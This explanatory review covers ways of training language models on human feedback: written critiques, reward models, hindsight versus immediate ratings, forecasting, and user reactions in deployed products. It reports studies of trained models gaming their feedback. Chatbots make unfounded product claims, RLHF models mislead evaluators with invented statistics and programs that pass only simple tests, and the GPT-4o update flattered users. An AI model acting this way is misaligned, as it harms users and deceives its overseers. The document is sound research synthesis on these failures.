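*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected critiques and edits for a much wider range of tasks. Two data companies recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Those who judged science or programming answers needed a relevant degree or work experience, and no annotators were allowed to use a language model. Three to five people each wrote a comment of 2 to 10 sentences on each chatbot reply, starting with a verdict from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The researchers kept the three comments whose verdicts agreed most closely.

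Other annotators then edited the replies to follow the comments. They skipped replies that most people had called perfect, because there was nothing to fix, and replies that most had called unhelpful, because those would have needed a complete rewrite. This produced 14,461 edited replies with an average of 2.3 usable comments each.

Early on, many editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they disliked. These edits shortened replies by 122 characters on average, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. Annotators later redid such tasks, and the researchers kept both versions of 3,274 replies as examples of bad and good editing. To check the remaining edits, the researchers had a Llama model compare each comment with the editor's written summary of changes, and they dropped comments that the summary didn't address. This check relies on the editors' own account of what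 they changed.

The team trained two 70-billion-parameter models, one to write feedback and one to edit. After supervised fine-tuning, the edit model returned about 30% of replies unchanged, even when the feedback pointed out clear faults. Most words in a human edit match the original, so copying everything gives a low training loss. Reinforcement learning with pairs of good and bad edits stopped the copying.

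When the system is in use, a chat model writes a reply, the feedback model writes ten comments, and the edit model revises the reply using up to three of them. The table shows results for Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter chat model. AI judges scored the replies on all three benchmarks.

| System | AlpacaEval (easy prompts) | MT-Bench (medium) | Arena Hard (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron alone | 57.6 | 8.98 | 85.0 |
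| Feedback and edit models | 62.8 | 9.16 | 87.0 |
| The same, edit model without reinforcement learning | 64.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 |
| Edit model trained without feedback or reinforcement learning | 67.4 | 9.14 | 84.5 |
| Nemotron comments on and edits its own reply | 64.6 | 9.11 | 84.6 |

The third and fourth rows show the effect of the feedback. Feedback lowered the score on easy prompts by 3.0 points and raised it on hard prompts by 1.9, but the 95% intervals on Arena Hard overlap. An edit model can evidently improve simple answers without feedback on what is wrong with them.

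More computation helped further. With eight first drafts and more comments on each, the system scored 91.0 on Arena Hard. Picking the best of 16 unedited drafts, which takes about as much generated text, scored 88.5. Using a better model to pick the final answer raised the system's score to 92.7, just above the 92.3 of DeepSeek R1, a leading model in early 2025. Human judges compared this kind of scaled-up system with Nemotron alone on 44 prompts. They found the system's answers better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09).

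These methods improve an answer at the time of use but don't change the model that wrote the first draft. In the shop example, the model would make the same mistake with the next customer, writing that she will get her money in two days, and the system would have to catch it again.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the system's answers to about 22,000 prompts. Without any feedback or editing at the time of use, Nemotron's score on Arena Hard rose from 85.0 to 88.4, and Llama 3.3's rose from 62.4 to 88.8. Nemotron had written the first drafts, so much of Llama's gain may come from copying a stronger model. Nemotron's own gain may come partly from selection rather than editing, since the system picked the best of several edited drafts and the researchers didn't train a model on drafts that were selected but not edited.

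### Rewarding a model for the right reasons

Two experiments from 2026 used written critiques. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a method they call RM-NLHF. They first measured how often generative reward models pick the right reply for the wrong reason, comparing the models' reasons with human critiques from HelpSteer3. This happened in 26% of correct choices for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models had only two replies to choose from, so even a guess would be right half the time. It hardly ever happened with mathematical problems, where it is hard to reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

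In RM-NLHF, a right choice gets a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the model's main arguments overlap enough with the human critique, and a wrong choice gets 0. Most of the training pairs had no human critique, so a second model learned to predict the bonus for them. Giving the bonus only on pairs with a critique worked worse than giving no bonus at all.

Across seven benchmarks, a seven-billion-parameter reward model averaged 61.6% without the bonus. The paper reports 64.8% for the full method, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. The researchers also trained a chat model with each reward model. AI judges preferred the one trained with RM-NLHF in 52% of comparisons and the one trained with the choice-only model in 39%.

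Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that a single bonus discards most of what a critique contains. They used 60,000 pairs with a known preferred reply, of which 12,000 also had human critiques, drawn from the HelpSteer3 part of the RM-NLHF data. Training works as follows:

1. Qwen3.7-Max, a large language model, turns each human critique into a short list of points that a good comparison should mention.
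2. A smaller model, the rubric generator, learns to write such lists from the prompt and the two replies alone, so it can also write them for the 48,000 pairs without critiques.
3. Another model, the verifier, labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's own critique.
4. The reward model earns 0 for a wrong choice and 1 + 0.5q for a right one.

If m points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, then

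q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the list for the refund replies has three points: draft A promises the money too early, draft A doesn't mention the return, and draft B gives the correct deadline. The reward model picks draft B. Its critique correctly notes the missing return, omits draft A's early deadline and wrongly calls draft B's deadline incorrect. With one point matched, one missed and one contradicted, q is 0.4 and the reward is 1.2. A critique that covered all three points would earn 1.5. Training on choices alone would give both critiques a reward of 1.

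The reward model also uses the labels when all eight of its attempts at a pair pick the wrong reply. It then revises one of the attempts with the list and labels in view, but isn't told which reply people preferred. Meanwhile, the rubric generator continues to train. On pairs without critiques, its reward is higher when its lists give higher scores to attempts that chose correctly.

The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two base models. The averages for the last four rows are calculated from the published scores.

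| Training | Qwen3 (4 billion) | Gemma 3 (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| SFT on the 12,000 critiques and choices | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on choices only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |
| EnGRICH without the bonus for reasons | 66.9% | 68.2% |
| EnGRICH without guided revision | 68.3% | 69.3% |
| EnGRICH with bonus and revision only on the 12,000 pairs | 67.2% | 67.4% |
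| EnGRICH with the rubric generator frozen after its first training | 66.2% | 66.7% |

EnGRICH beat training on choices alone by about three points with both models. RM-NLHF did not clearly beat training on choices alone with either model. This makes the gain reported in the original RM-NLHF paper look less certain, although Li and colleagues used fewer pairs and different base models.

The advantage carried over to a small chat model trained with the Gemma reward models. Its score on AlpacaEval rose from 39.6 to 42.8 with EnGRICH and to 40.5 with the reward model trained on choices alone. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, its score rose from 84.8 to 87.1 with EnGRICH and fell to 83.7 with the choices-only reward model.

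### Reasons given after the choice

People may explain a choice with a reason that didn't cause it. The employee might have disliked draft A's gushing tone, picked draft B, and only then noticed the false deadline. Her critique would still be useful for rewriting draft A, because the deadline is wrong. But the objection matters most for the third route, because a reward model that learns to repeat her reason would misjudge her next choice if she were comparing a gushing reply with a curt one and both gave the right deadline.

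The way annotators gave their feedback doesn't rule this out. Each HelpSteer3 comment opens with a verdict, and the critiques in EnGRICH explain preferences between two replies.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people's stated reasons are connected to their choices. In both RM-NLHF and EnGRICH, the bonus for matching human reasons improved predictions on benchmarks with other prompts and raters. Reasons unrelated to people's choices shouldn't have that effect. But a reward model can predict choices well while giving mostly different reasons. When the models had chosen correctly, Li and colleagues found that the overlap between human and machine critiques was only 18 to 19 out of 100, even after EnGRICH training. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much two people's reasons for the same choice would overlap.

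None of these experiments included a more direct test, which would be to repair the faults named in a critique and ask the same person to choose again. If the employee still prefers draft B after someone has corrected the deadline in draft A and added the return, her critique left out something that mattered to her.

### How much the interpreting model contributes

The experiment with 100 critiques offers some evidence that a model improves a reply more with a human critique than without one. The selected revisions addressed at least one point from the critique in 72% of cases. Revisions written without the critique did so in only 15%, so the model would rarely have found those faults by itself. But the model was from 2022, and addressing a point doesn't guarantee a better summary. In the 2023 experiment, Scheurer and colleagues had a language model pick the revision that best followed the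 critique. Its picks beat random ones 56% of the time, while the longest revisions beat random ones 65% of the time.

Saunders and colleagues compared revisions with and without machine-written critiques. The critiques helped only when the model wrote several and used the best one. Using the same computation to write several revisions without critiques and keep the best one seemed to work at least as well.

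A test in the RM-NLHF work better isolates the effect of the human text. Wang and colleagues asked language models whether 49 machine-written critiques were correct. GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when it judged the critiques directly and 86% when it compared their main arguments with a human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, went from 73% to 92%. The human critiques evidently contained information the models didn't find on their own, and the weaker model gained more from them. Both results rest on a few dozen hand-picked examples.

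In EnGRICH, the human critiques pass through three other models before they affect the reward model. The last row of the table gives the results with the rubric generator frozen, so that the critiques still shape every reward but the generator no longer adapts during training. This version did 0.3 points better than training on choices alone for Qwen3 and 0.8 points worse for Gemma 3. This suggests that almost all of EnGRICH's advantage depends on the generator's further training, for which most of the pairs supply only choices.

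These ablations remove parts of the method but keep the human critiques. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 choices and used 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 critiques. Accuracy and the quality of the model's reasons improved with each increase. But in the run without critiques, the rubric generator and verifier also received no initial training from Qwen3.7-Max, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the human critiques from the effect of that training. Separating them would require Qwen3.7-Max to write lists of points for the same pairs without reading the human critiques.

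### Writing time and cost

The experiments give little information about how much money or time it takes to write critiques. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on their 2023 dataset and evaluations. This is about $6 for each of the 6,398 posts, including those for testing, but it covers a choice, a critique, a written summary and the later judging. Both 2026 experiments reused existing critiques, so they had no writing time to measure.

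A HelpSteer3 comment averages 438 characters, or about 75 words, and comments on code are longer. An annotator typing 40 words a minute would need roughly two minutes to type 75 words, not counting the time needed to read the reply and check its facts.

None of these experiments compares critiques with choices at equal annotation time. In EnGRICH and RM-NLHF, the critiques supplement the choices, so the models trained with them used more human work. At two minutes each, 12,000 critiques take 400 hours. If choosing between two short replies takes 30 seconds, annotators could make 48,000 more choices in that time, so a fair comparison for EnGRICH would be a model trained on 108,000 choices instead of 60,000.

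With replies as short as the shop's, each critique therefore has to teach the model as much as four choices. A critique has to match fewer choices when the outputs are long, because each choice takes longer. At about seven minutes per choice, as in the experiment with highlighted passages and reasons, 400 hours would yield only about 3,400 more choices.

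## Experiments on judging before and after the outcome is known

An employee usually chooses, rates or criticises a refund reply before the customer has acted on it, so the feedback often contains a forecast. Experiments that also record what happened afterwards can show how accurate that forecast was.

### How advice distorts its own rating

Liang and colleagues contrast the foresight value of an exchange with an adviser, which is how helpful the person expects it to prove, with its hindsight value, which is judged once the outcome is known. Feedback given immediately after the exchange reflects the foresight value, which the adviser's own words can inflate.

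To make this precise, write s for the facts that decide how things turn out, such as what a product can do, and z for the person's state of mind after the exchange. The benefit the person gets, U(s, z), depends on both, because people act on what they believe. In simplified form, the two values are

foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the person's beliefs, b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from a simulator's beliefs, P(s)

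The adviser's words influence what the person does in both values, but they influence how well that action seems to turn out only in the foresight value.

Suppose a customer wants a kettle that keeps water warm and asks a shop's chatbot about a model whose description doesn't mention this feature. Twenty percent of such kettles have it. A kettle that keeps water warm is worth 1 to her, one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot says yes, she is 90% sure that the kettle has the feature and buys it. If the chatbot says the description doesn't specify, she buys nothing.

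| Chatbot's answer | Foresight value | Hindsight value, accurate simulator (20%) | Hindsight value, optimistic simulator (40%) | Simulator that believes the chatbot (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it does" | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| "The description doesn't say" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Immediate feedback rewards the chatbot's unfounded "yes". An accurate simulator penalises it, and so does one that doubles the true probability. But if the simulator treats the chatbot's answer as fact, the "yes" gets the same reward as it does under immediate feedback.

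Hiding the conversation from the simulator, as Liang and colleagues do, prevents this, but some simulator errors can still do harm. A simulator that estimated the chance at 60% would give the unfounded "yes" a value of 0.2 and so reward it. The chatbot couldn't increase that error by sounding more confident, but training could still teach it to recommend products the simulator overrates.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how much evaluators miss when they see only the early results. If benefits count for 10% less with each day of delay, evaluators who see only two weeks of results can miss up to 21% of the largest possible difference between two exchanges, and those who see a month can miss up to 4%.

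### Training with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each task, the customer has one essential requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses one of three options or none. The chatbot can see each option's price and eight features, some of them listed as unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask about them.

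The researchers score the decision by its true utility. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customer and simulated how the purchases turned out. It compared the service at two shops, either right after the conversations or after learning the outcomes. Smaller Llama models then learned from 10,000 of these comparisons per task. Both kinds of feedback were pairwise comparisons, so they differed in timing but not in format.

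In the shopping task, a Llama 2 model trained by reinforcement learning on immediate feedback earned almost perfect ratings from simulated customers, 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its average true utility was −0.71, so at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. Utility was higher with DPO on immediate feedback, at −0.51, possibly because the trial and error of reinforcement learning gives a model more opportunity to find persuasive false claims. With hindsight feedback, utility was 0.18 under either training method. In the restaurant and course tasks, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback improved utility.

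### A shopping test with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 online participants each use one of two Llama 3 chatbots, one trained by DPO on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Each participant received a requirement, asked about features or prices, and read pre-generated replies. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

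| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who asked for ratings only at the end of the chat would see no real difference between the chatbots, since a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. People's first ratings had no detectable correlation with true utility for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but they did correlate with it for the other chatbot.

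The gaps in the last three rows are too large to be chance variation among participants. However, the participants saw only ten shopping scenarios, and the statistical tests treat participants as independent even though groups of them read the same prepared replies. The results are therefore weaker evidence about other products than a sample of 200 might suggest. Participants also had an assigned requirement and didn't have to live with the television, so a choice they regretted had no consequences for them.

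People tested the chatbots but didn't supply the training feedback. To check the simulated customer, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten further scenarios. In all ten, the majority preferred the same shop as the language model. If the true rate of agreement were only 75%, this would still happen about 6% of the time.

### Limits of simulated hindsight

Reinforcement learning worked almost as well with a weaker simulator. When the seven-billion-parameter assistant model simulated the results itself, true utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, a difference that could be chance. But these outcomes were easy to simulate because they depended mainly on whether a product had a listed feature. For the refund reply, a simulator would need accurate information about how long the shop takes to pay refunds. If it simulated refunds arriving within two days, training would reward the false promise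 in draft A.

In one failure, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two options had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. An evaluator who learns only that this dishwasher has adjustable racks has no reason to complain, because the evaluator never hears about the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues call this limited knowledge partial hindsight. They also tested a version in which the evaluator learns about all the options. Real customers rarely get that much information, so hindsight ratings can reward an adviser for hiding a better alternative.

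The researchers also tested whether training on shopping changed the models' behaviour elsewhere. On HaluEval, which asks a model to recognise invented statements, Llama 3's accuracy on question answering was 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training on hindsight feedback. On TrustLLM, which tests trustworthiness, its average score for avoiding false statements was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight feedback. Immediate feedback thus did some harm outside shopping, while hindsight feedback raised scores by between one point on HaluEval's questions and 11 points on TrustLLM's. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and the results don't show how far current models would generalise from a single task.

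### Higher approval without more correct answers

Early approval can also mislead when an answer is already right or wrong but the evaluator fails to find out which. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied programming problems and questions about long passages. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a passage was correct, and they could read the passage. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests. The researchers knew the correct answers and had a full set of tests for each program.

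For the questions, the researchers trained one model with a general reward model based on ordinary chatbot users' preferences, and another with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
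|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any row. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become careless.

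The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on a few tests, which faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's own tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

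Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. The models' outputs became more correct, and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This supports feedback based on checked results, but here a developer can check the results without waiting, by running all the tests. No test can yet show whether a customer will be satisfied in two weeks.

The models had only about seven billion parameters, and more time might have protected the evaluators. The evaluators gave only a verdict and their confidence in it, so the experiment doesn't show whether marked errors or written critiques would have been more reliable.

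### Research ideas before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports expert scores for research ideas before and after they were carried out. The ideas were for research on language models, some proposed by human researchers and others by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After experts had scored the proposals, another 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing who had proposed the ideas.

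| Score from 1 to 10 | 19 human ideas, before → after | 24 AI ideas, before → after | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure beforehand and lower on every measure afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores did. The final difference could be due to chance when each idea counts once.

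The effectiveness score is the clearest example of how a rating can contain an unstated forecast. Before the work was done, reviewers could only guess whether a method would beat existing ones, and one wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict." Others judged how exciting the paper would be if the experiments succeeded. After the work was done, reviewers could see the results.

For human ideas, the average effectiveness score hardly changed, but the correlation of 0.02 indicates that the ideas reviewers expected to work did no better than the others. The reviewers' errors cancelled out in the average. All these correlations are imprecise because there were so few ideas. For the AI ideas, the correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54.

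The scores also changed for reasons other than the results. Si and colleagues recruited new reviewers for the second round, who judged a finished paper, including weaknesses in its experiments. In six AI projects, the researchers had replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, which made the work less convincing. Leaving these six out didn't change the conclusions. A cleaner test of hindsight would have the same reviewers score each idea twice, with only the results added the second time.

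### How well people predict results

If ratings contain poor forecasts, one remedy is to ask for the forecasts explicitly. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, measured how well people forecast. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes under 18 conditions, such as different bonuses or comparisons with other workers. They gave 208 academic experts the results of three conditions and asked them to predict the average number of points workers scored in each of the other 15.

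The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Averaging just five forecasts improved accuracy a lot, because individual errors partly cancelled out. Professors with more citations or with experience in the particular topic did no better than other experts.

Students and online workers made larger errors than the experts in predicting the number of points, but they ranked the conditions equally well. The rank correlation between an individual's predictions and the results was about 0.4 in each group. When predictions were pooled, the correlation was 0.95 for the online workers and 0.83 for the experts. People may therefore be able to tell which of two replies will work better even if they cannot predict how often either will work, which is a reason to ask them to compare expected results.

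Past accuracy was the best predictor of future accuracy. DellaVigna and Pope used people's accuracy on some conditions, along with measures such as effort and confidence, to pick the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students. These students beat the experts by 15% on other conditions. A company that collects outcome predictions could score some of its annotators' forecasts and select annotators in the same way.

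*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers a wider range of questions than earlier work, with 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had published results. The average forecast was again quite informative, but forecasters overestimated effects on average, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Academics did slightly better than others, though expertise in the particular field didn't help.

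Some comparisons with simple rules are less favourable to experts. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that the scientists' forecasts were never consistently better than simple models and often worse, partly because they overestimated how well interventions work. In *Stability of Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2022), experts predicted how much results would change with different participants or tasks. Assuming no change predicted the results very well, and the experts' forecasts added little. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters were too optimistic about a treatment that had no effect. Those who called themselves experts were especially unwilling to accept new information that it didn't work.

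In all these cases, researchers could check the forecasts because they had tried each option. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) recommends testing many treatments at once, in one population and with the same measure of success. *Megastudies* describes a 2021 example in which 30 scientists, working in small teams, designed 54 ways to encourage exercise and tested them on 61,293 people.

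These findings concern average results for large groups. Predicting whether one customer will complain is probably harder, because much depends on circumstances the employee can't see. The forecasters also worked from researchers' neutral descriptions, whereas an employee reads the AI system's own words, which may themselves raise expectations.

### Predictions by language models

Language models can also forecast the results of experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the answers of participants in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

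Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of economic studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. For 862 results from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082. The models also indicated their uncertainty well, giving wider ranges for effects that turned out to be harder to predict. The benchmarks are statistical, so they don't show how people would have done on the same studies.

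Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how much a proposed change to a program would improve or worsen its score on a machine learning task. They analysed 269 such changes. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly 82% of the time and accounted for 49% of the variation in the results. It consistently underestimated large changes in score, whereas the human forecasters of social science results overestimated effects. The share of the variation it accounted for ranged from 39% on identifying dog breeds to 94% on classifying toxic comments.

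These models did much better than the reviewers of research ideas, but their task was easier. They saw the exact code change and predicted a single measured score, whereas the reviewers had to imagine an entire project.

### Stated predictions as training data

None of these experiments compared a model trained on people's stated outcome predictions with one trained on their ratings, so they don't show whether a model learns more from predictions or ratings. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues mention work that used predicted scores as a training reward, but a language model made those predictions.

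The success of hindsight feedback doesn't show that predicting outcomes would also help, because the evaluators in Liang and colleagues' experiments learned something about the outcome that a forecaster wouldn't have known. A customer who believes a chatbot's false claim about 8K resolution will rate the conversation highly and also predict a high probability of being satisfied with the television.

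The developer can later check the forecasts against outcomes, but correcting for average optimism may not be enough. Suppose employees give an 80% chance of success to equal numbers of honest replies and false promises. The honest replies succeed 80% of the time and the false promises 20%. The developer finds that only half of the replies succeeded and lowers every forecast to 50%. The forecasts are now correct on average, but a false promise still earns the same reward as an honest reply.

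Optimism that raises every forecast equally is less of a problem, because it doesn't change the order of the replies. To correct optimism that depends on a reply's wording, the developer could also train the reward model on the recorded results, so that it learns which kinds of reply disappoint customers. Forecasts would then be most useful for results that take months to arrive.

A direct test could randomly assign employees to rate replies immediately, to predict the probability of a specific event such as a second complaint within two weeks, or to rate replies after seeing the result. Each group would have the same total working time. The researchers would train one model on each group's feedback and compare the models on real customers' outcomes. Half of the employees who rate or predict immediately could also receive the shop's payment times. If that improved ratings as much as predictions,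 the employees' main problem would be that they lacked facts, and asking for a probability wouldn't solve it.

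## Evidence from deployed products

A deployed product collects feedback from people who use its outputs for their own purposes. They know what they wanted, and some of them find out whether the output worked. But the records that a company might train on are biased, because users choose whether to respond and the product controls what they see.

### Who responds, and to what

| Record | Who or what is missing | How the product's own choices affect it |
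|---|---|---|
| Thumbs, stars and emoji reactions | Most users, who never click | Users judge one output without seeing the alternatives |
| Accepted suggestions | People who never looked, since products often count silence as rejection | Filters hide suggestions that seem unlikely to succeed |
| Edits | Errors the user overlooked, and changes made in another program | Users can edit only the drafts that the product offers |
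| Follow-up messages | Users who leave, satisfied or not | A reply that ends with a question draws more answers |
| Later results | Customers who give up or go elsewhere | The result of the unused output stays unknown |

Suppose the shop sends one reply to each of 10,000 customers and satisfies 80% of them. If 1% of the satisfied customers and 4% of the dissatisfied ones rate their reply, the shop gets 80 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down, an approval rate of 50%. A new model then ends every reply with "Have a wonderful day!", and twice as many satisfied customers leave a rating. Approval rises to 67%, although no more customers are satisfied.

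The shop can correct for its own choice of replies by randomising some of them and weighting by propensity, but this doesn't show what customers who left no feedback thought. Many companies run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a product and show which version gets more thumbs up, but a version can get more of them just by changing which users click.

### Star ratings and searches at eBay

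In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried to train a translation model on feedback from eBay shoppers. Shoppers who held the mouse over a Spanish product title saw the English original and could rate the translation from one to five stars. The researchers had about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and more than half of the titles had a five-star average.

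Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05), although the experts also agreed little with one another (kappa of 0.12). For a listing of bush beans, shoppers gave the translation one star and the experts gave it 4.7 on average. Three other annotators checked 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and agreed with 42% of them, mostly the high ones.

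The model was first trained on general texts that contained no product titles. In the table, "imitating" means training it to reproduce translations that eBay's own system had shown to shoppers.

| Training | BLEU (higher is better) | TER (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 57.6 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.2 | 57.8 |
| The same ratings, assigned to titles at random | 28.2 | 57.6 |
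| Imitating all rated translations | 34.5 | 48.0 |
| Imitating only those with five stars | 34.4 | 48.0 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.2 | 48.1 |
| Imitating translations that shoppers clicked in a search | 34.4 | 47.9 |
| The same, with rewards for words from the search | 34.5 | 46.9 |

Real ratings were no more useful than random ones. A more elaborate method, which also predicted ratings for new translations, raised the predicted rating by 1.5 points but worsened TER to 64.3. The predictions were far too high for translations with serious faults.

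Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that shoppers may have been judging the picture, the product or the purchase, and that some ratings may have been malicious. Nobody had told shoppers what the stars meant. In their later comparison of ratings and pairwise choices, they add that the same training methods had worked with simulated ratings of product titles, which supports their suspicion that the shoppers' ratings were unreliable.

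The search records contain more specific information. When a shopper types a query in Spanish, eBay translates it into English to find products, then translates their titles into Spanish. A shopper looking for a bicycle lock may type "candado bicicleta" but see a title that uses "cerradura", another word for a lock. The researchers rewarded the model for using the shopper's words in titles that the shopper had clicked. The query therefore supplies a word missing from the translation, much as an edit does.

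With this reward, the share of query words that appeared in the titles rose from 46% to 68%. Imitating the same clicked titles had already raised it to 63% and produced nearly all of the gain in BLEU. Most of the improvement therefore came from copying a system that already translated product titles, while the search signal itself added about five percentage points of matching words and improved TER by one point. The researchers measured this on stored data, not in a live trial.

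### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's chatbot lets users add a heart to a reply, and about one message in a thousand receives one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts, treating every reply without a heart as a negative example. They used it to train three chat models that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted hearts alongside helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to the three models, each of which received at least a million prompts.

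| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies that contain "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because users were assigned at random, the trial shows that the training caused the additional hearts. An increase of 28% amounts to about 280 more hearts per million prompts. The smaller increase is less certain because its p-value of 0.034 assumes that prompts are independent, and one enthusiastic user can send many. The helpfulness scores come from a reward model rather than from users.

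Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every turn. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones.

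Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. Users whose first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation may arise because people who like the chatbot both give hearts and come back. The randomised trial measured hearts rather than retention, so it doesn't show that a model that gets more hearts also retains more users.

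Rewarding different user reactions can have opposite effects on conversations. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used records from an earlier chatbot to favour messages that kept people talking. One signal based on conversation length gave a 12-point lead over the baseline in annotators' judgments. But the simplest signal, whether the user replied, produced the most controversial messages, possibly because people reply to provocation. A signal that combined length with signs of joy cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

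### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes a model update's sycophancy to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company considers this signal useful in general, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but user feedback can favour agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

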